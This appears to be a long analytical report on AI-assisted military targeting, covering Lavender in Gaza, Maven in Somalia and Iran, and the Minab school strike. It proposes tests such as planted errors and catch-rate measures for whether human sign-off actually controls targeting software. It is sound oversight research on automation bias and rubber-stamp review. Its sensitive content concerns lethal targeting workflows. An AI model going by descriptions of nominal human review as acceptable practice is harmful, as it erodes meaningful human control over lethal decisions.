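Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the lists and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but confirmed no other details. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision, and he said that nobody senior made such decisions.

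Some of the officers defended the method. One argued that checking a junior fighter was not worth an analyst's time in a war, and that the army had to accept the resulting errors. B. trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He had a point about grief, but the machine's lack of emotion did not protect the families, since the same angry and exhausted people were setting its threshold and asking for more targets.

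### How many sources stand behind each claim

| Claim | Reported sources |
|---|---|
| Order of 7 October and allowance of 20 | The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom helped choose or approve targets, and read dozens of military records; the military confirmed that its rules had changed |
| Lavender had a central role | Six intelligence officers |
| About 37,000 people marked | Four of the six |
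| Allowance for junior fighters | Two of the six: one said 20, the other 15 |
| Unguided bombs for junior fighters | Three intelligence officers |
| Accuracy of 90 per cent | "The sources", number not given |
| Check of about 20 seconds | One, B. |

The Guardian does not independently confirm +972 Magazine's claims, because Abraham shared the same six accounts with it before publication. A reader could also overcount the witnesses, because the Guardian attributes the remarks about coldness and about 20 seconds to two different people, while +972 Magazine attributes both to B.

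JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* says The New York Times confirmed and deepened the earlier Israeli reporting, which is true of the looser limits on civilian deaths. On Lavender, however, Ynetnews' summary of the newspaper's findings describes only a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the military's description. The summary adds that six officers said such databases sometimes contained outdated information, but it doesn't mention a score or a 20-second check.

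The six officers' accounts also conflict on timing. The army reportedly approved the unchecked use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior fighters stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands of people a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Practices may have differed between units. Nobody has established how many people the military killed because it accepted a Lavender score without checking it.

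### The military's reply

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the IDF's full statement. The IDF said Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed fighters whom the military may attack. It also said that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and IDF directives.

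On civilian deaths, the IDF said that its procedures require it to assess the expected military advantage and harm for each target individually, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that most of its munitions were guided and that its aircraft could also drop unguided bombs with high precision.

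In a longer account of its procedures, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering legal and humanitarian matters. No one may rely solely on a person's presence in Lavender. A related tool, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings for analysts to investigate, and they may not rely solely on its suggestions either. The procedures "do not permit carrying out strikes on a category basis". In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that the tools had if anything reduced harm to civilians.

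The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whose defence of the process Elliott summarises, also say the software is used at a very early stage. More senior intelligence officers and legal advisers then examine its suggestions in a "target room". Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets and send them back.

If analysts, lawyers and commanders did this work for every junior fighter, most of the case that there was hidden delegation fails. But the IDF's statements mainly describe what its rules require, while the six officers described what they did. The statements are also consistent with a casualty allowance that only determines when a commander must ask a superior.

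The IDF's denial that it uses software to predict who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the February 2023 lecture. The officer, who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He added that people make the final decisions. The IDF could reply that he was talking about a different tool, since nobody outside the IDF has confirmed that it was Lavender.

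### Design and use

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both accounts may be largely true. The IDF describes what it designed the tools to do and how its process is supposed to work, while the six officers describe what happened under extreme pressure. In practice, a tool built to suggest people for further study became a way of validating them as targets. Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

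He also doubts that lawyers could have kept up. Mimran estimated that the relevant command had at most about 50 lawyers working in rotation, and Elliott guesses that perhaps ten were available for targeting at any one time. With ten lawyers and 36 targets an hour, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, working without a break. That is hasty for a decision about a family home but far longer than 20 seconds, so the pace of the strikes alone does not prove that legal review was meaningless. Whether it was would also depend on how many targets the army had examined before the war.

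Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that having a lawyer review every target is good practice but not always possible, and that failing to do so does not show a permissive culture. He distrusted conclusions drawn from unnamed sources, and thought one could reasonably conclude from the same facts that the IDF cares about the law and uses technology to reduce harm. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October who needed urgent support, and that 3,600 targets could hardly all have been active rocket launchers.

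Sylvia, writing for RUSI, concluded that outsiders could not fully verify either account without access to the systems, but he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike. He suspected that legal advice sometimes amounted to checking the expected deaths against an acceptable number. He also noted +972 Magazine's claim that the army had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If this is true, the army gave up its best chance to find out whether Lavender's 90 per cent accuracy figure was correct in use.

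Sylvia (2025) returned to the subject in a review of what outsiders could understand about the systems, and the dispute has since grown. In September 2026, Abraham and Szor (2026) presented *‘NAZA’*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, in which Israeli participants testify about the killing of civilians. The directors argue that the killing was calculated and intentional. According to Kampmark (2026), in *The language of extermination*, the IDF responded with a document accusing the directors of giving a distorted and misleading picture of how it plans strikes. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. A reviewer could test that objection by asking each witness which step of the process they had carried out themselves.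 B., for instance, described his own 20-second checks but may not have known what a lawyer did afterwards.

Ben Daniel goes further than Elliott, arguing that artificial intelligence made killing on this scale possible because it supplied thousands of targets that the army could approve one at a time. Halevi's answer to Netanyahu supports part of this, since the army lacked enough approved targets but soon had them. But people decided to include junior fighters, accept 20 civilian deaths and lower the threshold when the list ran short. By February 2026 Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, but that total does not show how many of the dead had been marked by Lavender.

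### One junior fighter at home

In an invented example, a man of 23 guards a tunnel for a Hamas battalion and lives in a three-storey house with his parents, his wife, two children and a brother's family. In an earlier war, Israeli forces would probably have left him alone unless they found him outside or fighting. In the second half of October 2023, Lavender gives him a high score, partly because his phone is often in contact with known members' phones. An officer hears a man's voice on the phone. That night the tracking software shows that he has come home, the model estimates that seven civilians are in the house, and an officer approves the strike.

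The table shows who or what decided each question according to the press reports, and how the answer would differ if the IDF's account is right.

| Question | As reported | If the Israeli account is right |
|---|---|---|
| May officers attack a junior fighter at home? | The military leadership decided, on 7 October | No change |
| Is this man a fighter? | Lavender's score and whoever set the threshold | An analyst examines the evidence and an intelligence officer approves |
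| When does the attack take place? | The tracking software gives the signal, from a list that a fairly junior officer could extend | A commander decides whether to strike; the IDF's two statements do not mention this software |
| Which weapon? | An unguided bomb, to save expensive ones | Staff choose a munition to suit the house and its surroundings |
| How many civilians are inside? | Mainly phone activity in the wider area | Staff use various methods and all reasonably available information |
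| Are those deaths acceptable? | The allowance of 15 or 20 | The commander weighs them against the value of killing this man |
| Who may sign? | A mid-ranking officer, under the order | No change |

The first and last answers do not depend on Lavender, so they stay the same. The IDF has acknowledged that it changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, and it regards any member of Hamas's armed wing as a lawful target. Even the most careful analyst would therefore have been identifying members of a category that the leadership had approved for attack on the first afternoon of the war.

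The answer to the second question could decide whether the man lives. An analyst with time to examine the evidence might discover that the phone now belongs to his brother, a baker, or that the tunnel guard left Hamas a year ago. According to the reports, nobody was required to check. The leadership had never heard of the man, the engineers had not ordered a strike, and the officer who signed off on it had checked only that the target was male.

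The IDF could also be right about one question and wrong about another. Suppose an analyst spends an hour confirming that the man guards the tunnel. The officer who signs may still compare an estimate of seven civilian deaths with the allowance of 20 and approve the strike, without asking whether killing one tunnel guard is worth the deaths of his parents, his wife and his children. Or a commander may agonise over the seven civilians in the house but never learn that the man with the phone is the baker.

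## Measuring what the final sign-off changes

The IDF and the six intelligence officers disagree about what people did before they signed. An inspector with access to a unit's records can ask how many strikes would have come out differently if an automatic yes had replaced the signing officer. The answer depends less on anyone's memory. If hardly any would have, either the nominations were already very good or the officer was only ratifying the sorting, and the inspector has to find out which.

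### The replacement test

The answer depends on three quantities. The error share is the proportion of nominations that are wrong, because the target does not belong to the approved category or the strike should not go ahead for some other reason. The catch rate is the proportion of wrong nominations that the officer stops. The false-block rate is the proportion of sound nominations that the officer stops by mistake. For N nominations:

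strikes changed = N × [error share × catch rate + (1 − error share) × false-block rate]

wrong strikes approved = N × error share × (1 − catch rate)

An automatic yes has a catch rate and a false-block rate of zero.

In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 vehicles as rocket trucks, and 100 of them are wrong. The officer stops 20 of the wrong nominations and approves the rest. That leaves 80 wrong strikes among 980, or 8.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if every nomination were approved automatically. The officer has changed 20 outcomes in 1,000, sparing the people in those 20 vehicles.

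Then somebody lowers the software's threshold, and 500 more vehicles enter the queue. Their scores are lower, so more of them are misidentified, 150 in all. The officer still catches one error in five.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 250 |
| Wrong nominations stopped | 20 | 50 |
| Strikes approved | 980 | 1,450 |
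| Wrong strikes approved | 80 | 200 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 8.2 per cent | 13.8 per cent |

The change of threshold added 120 wrong strikes, so whoever made it affected the outcome more than the officer did. The officer appears more vigilant than before because refusals rose from 20 to 50. But to bring wrong strikes back down to 80, the officer would have to catch 68 per cent of the errors instead of 20 per cent.

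The assumption that the officer still catches one in five wrong nominations is generous, because each nomination gets only two-thirds of the time it did before if the shift is no longer. Something similar may have happened in software development, where *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked code reviews at a company that had ordered a doubling of output. The number of approvals without comment per human reviewer rose, while the number of reviews with comments stayed comparatively flat. This is only suggestive, because a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment. If the officer's catch rate fell to one in ten, 225 of 1,475 approved strikes would be wrong, or 15.3 per cent.

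Thresholds can also determine which cases a person sees. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds, in which software decides the cases above the upper one and below the lower one, and people review the uncertain cases in between. A targeting cell that worked this way would carry out some strikes without human review, and the person who set the upper threshold would have decided how many.

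### Changes for the better and for the worse

If the officer in the original example also stops 45 of the 900 sound nominations, the number of changed outcomes rises from 20 to 65. But 80 of the 935 approved strikes are still wrong, a slightly higher share than before. An officer who refused a random tenth of the nominations would change 100 outcomes and leave about 10 per cent of the approved strikes wrong. An inspector should therefore count good and bad refusals separately. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about oversight in general, warning that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight and that somebody also has to review individual cases.

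Adding a person can make decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a formal measure of how much the person contributes, and applied it to a weapon that classifies targets but leaves the decision to an operator:

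human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the machine's classification, Z is whether the force attacks, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the classification is known. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0. If the outcome is independent of the classification, the share is 1.

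In the invented example, suppose the software picked its 1,000 nominations from 10,000 vehicles and nobody attacked the other 9,000. The human share is then about 3 per cent for the officer who catches 20 errors and about 11 per cent for the one who refuses one in ten nominations at random. The formula measures the size of an officer's influence but not its quality.

Douer and Meyer also calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do, given independent information and full knowledge of how good the machine is. The human share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if the machine is three times as good. A low share can therefore be reasonable if the machine is that much better.

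One exception matters for targeting. The human share can rise to 40 or 50 per cent, even when the machine is three times as good, if the operator weighs the harm of a wrongful attack very differently from the machine's designers. So an officer who cares much more about civilians than the threshold implies should overrule the software quite often. But the model leaves out fatigue and time pressure, so it describes an officer working in better conditions than the major at ten past three in the morning.

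Asking officers whether they felt in control can't replace counting how often their sign-off changed the decision. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) treat a person's observed and felt contributions as separate quantities, because people may misjudge how much they affect a process.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose officers in two units each review 1,000 nominations, approving 980 and refusing 20. In the first unit, the analysts prepare carefully, so only 20 nominations are wrong, and the officer refuses all of them. In the second, 100 are wrong and the officer refuses 20 of those. Both logs show the same 98 per cent approval rate, but the first unit has carried out no wrong strikes and the second has carried out 80.

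If a third unit has no wrong nominations, the officer should approve everything, and replacing the officer with an automatic yes would change nothing in that batch. But the officer may still be in control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that someone who watches and deliberately does not intervene still contributes something, because they would have stopped a defective output. The replacement test therefore has to cover wrong nominations that could have arrived as well as those that did, which requires measuring the catch rate rather than the number of strikes changed in a good month.

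An inspector cannot calculate the catch rate from the log, because it does not show which approved strikes were wrong. The inspector can estimate the share of nominations that were wrong by having a separate team re-examine a random sample, including approved ones, with as much time and intelligence as the team needs. If the team finds that 10 per cent were wrong and the officers refused 2 per cent, then even if every refusal was correct, the officers missed four errors in five.

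The sample has to come from current operations, because an error share measured in summer could be badly wrong by winter. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests of the US military's Maven platform, the software identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

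### Planted test cases

A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant wrong nominations and count how many the officer stops. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Real bombs and guns rarely turn up in luggage, so software adds pictures of them to some of the X-ray images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this, and that it is also used to identify screeners who miss too much. They warn that the images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful.

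*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar tests for people who approve the actions of AI agents. Testers submit proposals that are harmless but materially wrong and block them before they take effect.

In a targeting cell, the block would have to sit between the officer's signature and anyone who could act on it. It would have to work every time, because a planted nomination needs a location and there might be a real house there. Replaying old cases on a separate system is safer, but officers who know they are being tested are likely to take more care. With only ten planted errors, an officer who stops two could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent.

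Planted errors must also resemble the errors that the software actually makes. Writing about software security, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an equation that explains why:

chance that an error occurs and gets through = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the software and the person checking it tend to make errors on the same cases. Suppose that half of the 1,000 vehicles appear in clear video and half in poor video. The software makes 20 errors in the clear half, of which the officer catches 16, and 80 errors in the poor half, of which the officer catches 4. The catch rate is 20 per cent. If an inspector plants 100 errors in each half, the same officer catches 80 in the clear video and 5 in the poor, for a rate of 42.5 per cent. The test more than doubles the officer's apparent catch rate because half of the planted errors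 are in clear video, compared with a fifth of the software's own errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the software's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. Here the miss rates are 80 and 57.5 per cent, a ratio of about 1.4. A ratio above 1 means that the officer and the software tend to fail on the same cases.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, which might cover staff training or the presence of a stop button. Checklists take few resources, but a unit can pass one without its staff ever catching an error. Tests take far more resources, need specialists and may not carry over to another setting. They also can't settle questions that have no agreed right answer. A planted case can show whether an officer notices eight people in a house where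 the screen shows two, but not whether eight deaths would be excessive.

### Do people correct the machine?

The most relevant military experiment suggests that people can resist bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 young civilians from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. Participants first had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft themselves. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered advice, and participants could keep or change their answer.

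The main comparison covered AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check all three features themselves. Across all these trials, including those where the advice was correct, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. But both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all the trials compared, which may reflect confidence in their own answers more than distrust of the AI.

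The result is an encouraging sign that training helps, but the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways, and no lives were at stake. The set-up also helped the cadets, because they committed to an answer before they saw the advice and had the aircraft in front of them. By contrast, an officer working through a queue of nominations sees the machine's answer first.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference to AI advice when people had little to check it against. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could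 then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

Before receiving the robot's advice, participants were right in 72.1 per cent of trials. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, not much better than guessing. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their minds. Their position resembled that of an officer who has only a vague impression of the target and a confident recommendation, although the task was not meant to reproduce military procedures.

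A nomination may also influence people just by narrowing the choice. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 149 people saw a picture of a robber and three faces that software had supposedly matched to it, with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were about equally likely to pick any of the three. As far as was known, none of the three was the robber, yet 110 participants picked one. Most participants did badly on an attention check, so the scores' lack of effect on the final choice may not mean much.

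Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories with what they believed was help from AI. According to the review, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system before it made mistakes.

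*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance on AI advice in studies where experts did a task that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found over-reliance used online workers with no stake in the result. An armed force should therefore test its own officers on its own cases before assuming they will either resist bad advice or follow it.

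Two other studies are relevant to the major's night. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that displaying the machine's confidence did not help people use its advice more accurately in a task managing uninhabited vehicles. The 84 per cent on the major's screen may therefore be of little help. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied people looking for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection or classification when they were alert, and when they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

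### Evidence, time and refusals that hold

An officer can catch an error only with information that the software lacked or misread. If the 84 per cent match rests on a phone and the officer checks it against the same phone's location, the check adds almost nothing. Live video or a report from someone nearby could reveal a mistake. An inspector should list the sources the officer could open and then check which ones the officer opened. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) suggests asking whether the operator can explain why the system recommended this target and which things it cannot tell apart, such as a weapon and a shovel.

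The same applies to a second signature. The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, requires at least two competent people to verify certain biometric identifications separately before anyone acts on them. If two officers each catch 20 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 36 per cent, leaving 64 wrong strikes in the invented example instead of 80. If the second officer sees the same screen and the first officer's approval, the second check could add almost nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and that they give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

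Time per case can rule out real review but cannot prove that it happened. If opening the video and reading the intelligence takes three minutes, an officer who signs after 15 seconds has not done both. The reported 20-second check in Gaza would be too short by this measure, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. An officer can also leave a case open for ten minutes without reviewing it. The inspector should therefore compare times for easy and difficult cases, since an officer who spends the same 15 seconds on a tank in a field and a van beside a farmhouse is probably not examining either.

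Nearly all the military AI bills that US senators introduced in May and June 2026 require some form of human control, but Just Security points out that they don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

Officers must also be free to refuse. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation and a call to an irritated colonel, officers have a reason to approve doubtful cases. An inspector can compare the paperwork required for each decision and check what happened to the officers who refused most often. Tests with planted errors can make officers refuse too often if they lose their posts for missing errors but face no penalty for blocking sound nominations, so the tests should include sound nominations too.

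A refusal also has to stop the strike. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to controlling software agents, recommends following a proposed action from approval to execution to check whether a rejection blocks every path and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. The guide's author reports that their own approval queue failed this audit. In a targeting cell, a van that one major refuses at 3:10 might be nominated again at 4:00 under a new number and sent to another major. If 15 of the 20 wrong nominations that the officer stopped are resubmitted and somebody else approves them, the officer has prevented only five wrong strikes. A strike can also bypass most of the review, as Talon Anvil's use of the self-defence label showed.

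### A signature that changes nothing

If an inspector finds that the major almost never changes an outcome, a commander might still defend the signature because it assigns responsibility. So many people contribute to a strike that each can point to somebody else. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) call this the problem of many hands in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. A signature at least gives an inquiry somebody to question first. It may also make people earlier in the process more careful, if the major might ask them awkward questions.

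As the argument about care implies, the replacement test can miss errors that analysts avoid because they expect review. Suppose that analysts who expect questions from the major submit 50 wrong nominations in 1,000, and would submit 100 if they knew that approval was automatic. The major catches ten of the 50, leaving 40 wrong strikes. Replacing the major for that one batch would add ten wrong strikes, but a permanent replacement would add 60 per 1,000 nominations once analysts knew that approval was automatic. An inspector can look for this effect by comparing the share of wrong nominations before and after a unit introduces serious review.

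Analysts have little reason to fear questions from a major who signs after four seconds, and they may become less careful if each assumes that someone later in the process will catch the mistakes. Blame can't make software more careful, though it could influence the people who set the threshold if it ever reached them.

Once an inquiry identifies the major who signed, it may well stop looking for the other people involved. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which a person must answer, from causal responsibility, the person's actual effect on the outcome. Someone with much role responsibility but little causal responsibility may be blamed for faults in a system they could not control. An article in Small Wars Journal warns that signing can leave operators legally responsible for results they could not realistically predict or prevent.

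If the purpose is to assign responsibility, more people should sign, each for what they decided. Baum and Laux treat setting limits beforehand as a distinct kind of control, provided that the person who sets them can see how the system behaves in use and revise them. In the van case, whoever set the threshold at 80 per cent could sign for that number and for checking how often the system is wrong about vehicles that score just above it. The analyst could sign for the finding that the phone belongs to a member of a rocket crew. The major would then sign for what was visible at the farm that night, though that signature is worth little if the screen showed only a map and two numbers.

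## The Maven system in Somalia and Iran: what is known about approval at high speed

The Pentagon could run these tests on Maven, its main targeting software, but it has not published how often officers refuse a nomination or fail to catch a wrong one. Outsiders must rely on strike counts, casualty records, officials' speeches and leaks from an investigation. They can learn a good deal from these sources about the system's speed, but much less about who decides.

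### What Maven does and what people still do

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to search drone footage for people, vehicles and militant hideouts. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the American data company Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

Palantir's Maven Smart System now covers many of the steps that NATO staff went through for the warehouse. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The software combines enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture. For a given target, it identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a line of attack and a munition. A commander can then choose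 a strike package by clicking on the screen.

Since late 2024 the system has also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, although the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use. Klare reports that commanders can ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the software can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

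People still maintain the underlying records, choose what to ask for, validate targets and approve strikes. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), though most presumably never approve a strike. Stanley said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Each transfer may have led somebody to look at the target again. An armed force should find out whether such steps catch errors before removing them.

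Software can affect who is attacked even if it only detects objects. Shabibi describes an October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State's leader near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander judged it a threat and called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

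### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. The United States had by then been carrying out covert raids and drone strikes in the country for over a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, compares the periods before and after Maven arrived. The number of strikes the algorithms assisted is classified, so outsiders can only compare civilian harm across those two periods, not between strikes that used the software and strikes that did not.

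Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced Maven. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. This conflicts with advocates' frequent promise that military AI will reduce civilian deaths. The terrain was not new to the software, since the military had trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

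The rules for strikes had changed in the same year, which makes it harder to blame Maven for the increase. In March 2017, President Donald Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This exempted strikes there from Obama-era rules that had required near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured. In October, Trump replaced those rules with looser ones. Looser rules can increase civilian harm without any new software, because they allow more strikes and more risk to civilians in each one. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, which fits this explanation.

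The dates allow a partial test of whether the looser rules or Maven caused any rise in civilian deaths per strike. From April to November 2017, the first set of looser rules applied but Maven had not yet arrived. If deaths per strike rose in those months and then levelled off, the rules are the likelier cause. If the rise began only in 2018, it could be due to Maven, the October rules or a change in the fighting. Eight months may also contain too few strikes for a reliable average, since one strike that killed many civilians could double it. A researcher would need to track the number of strikes separately from deaths per strike, because an increase in either could raise total deaths.

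The rules and the software may also have multiplied each other's effects. In an invented example, analysts put forward 20 targets a year and the old rules allow strikes on 30 per cent of them, or six. Looser rules allow 60 per cent, or 12. If Maven then doubles the number of targets to 40, the looser rules allow 24 strikes. Of the 18 additional strikes, 12 required the looser rules and 12 required Maven, including six that required both. An inspector who examined only the software would find no fault in it and could not explain why strikes had quadrupled.

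### How fast the strikes came in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a US Central Command figure of more than 13,000 in 38 days. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes.

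A more specific claim emerged from an air pollution lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP had brought against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the gas turbines that power its data centres. The government asked the court to dismiss the case and submitted a sworn statement by Stanley, which the Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes. Stanley stated that xAI's Grok model, working through Maven, had enabled American forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". According to Terrill's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), these were the first four days of combat.

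Stanley was trying to show that Grok's power supply mattered to national security, so he had a reason to emphasise Grok's contribution. Common Dreams points out that he did not identify any of the 2,000 targets. Other accounts credit Claude with much of the same work, and both models may have contributed to the same strikes. His statement is therefore better evidence of the number of strikes than of how much they depended on Grok.

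A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, and 2,000 in 96 hours is one every 173 seconds. Over the whole 38 days, the average was one about every 253 seconds. The time an officer had for each target depends on how many officers were approving strikes in parallel, which is not public. On the first day, a single officer working around the clock would have had 86 seconds per target, while 30 officers would each have had 43 minutes.

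Many of the targets will also have been buildings, which staff can study years ahead, so a quick signature may have been as reasonable as it was for the warehouse. The short interval would be more worrying for targets that staff found during the day. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". In military usage, "dynamic" normally describes targets that were not planned in advance. Officials have not disclosed how many of the first day's targets were dynamic.

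Some of the speed was in tasks other than choosing targets. The Washington Institute cites a general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

A Bloomberg investigation provides better evidence than the average interval does that haste affected the checks. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the investigation, which was based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault left less time for additional confirmations.

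### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The building was a target, listed in American databases as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The record of the site was once accurate, because the school building used to stand inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, found that a wall was built between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. An analysis published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found a play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site,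 but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to Torpey, those remarks never reached the people who built the strike package.

Staff entered the old record into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users had expected the software to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that checks for inconsistencies and for facts that should rule out a target. The function has reportedly caught some anomalies already, so the check was technically possible, whether or not anyone had asked Palantir for it.

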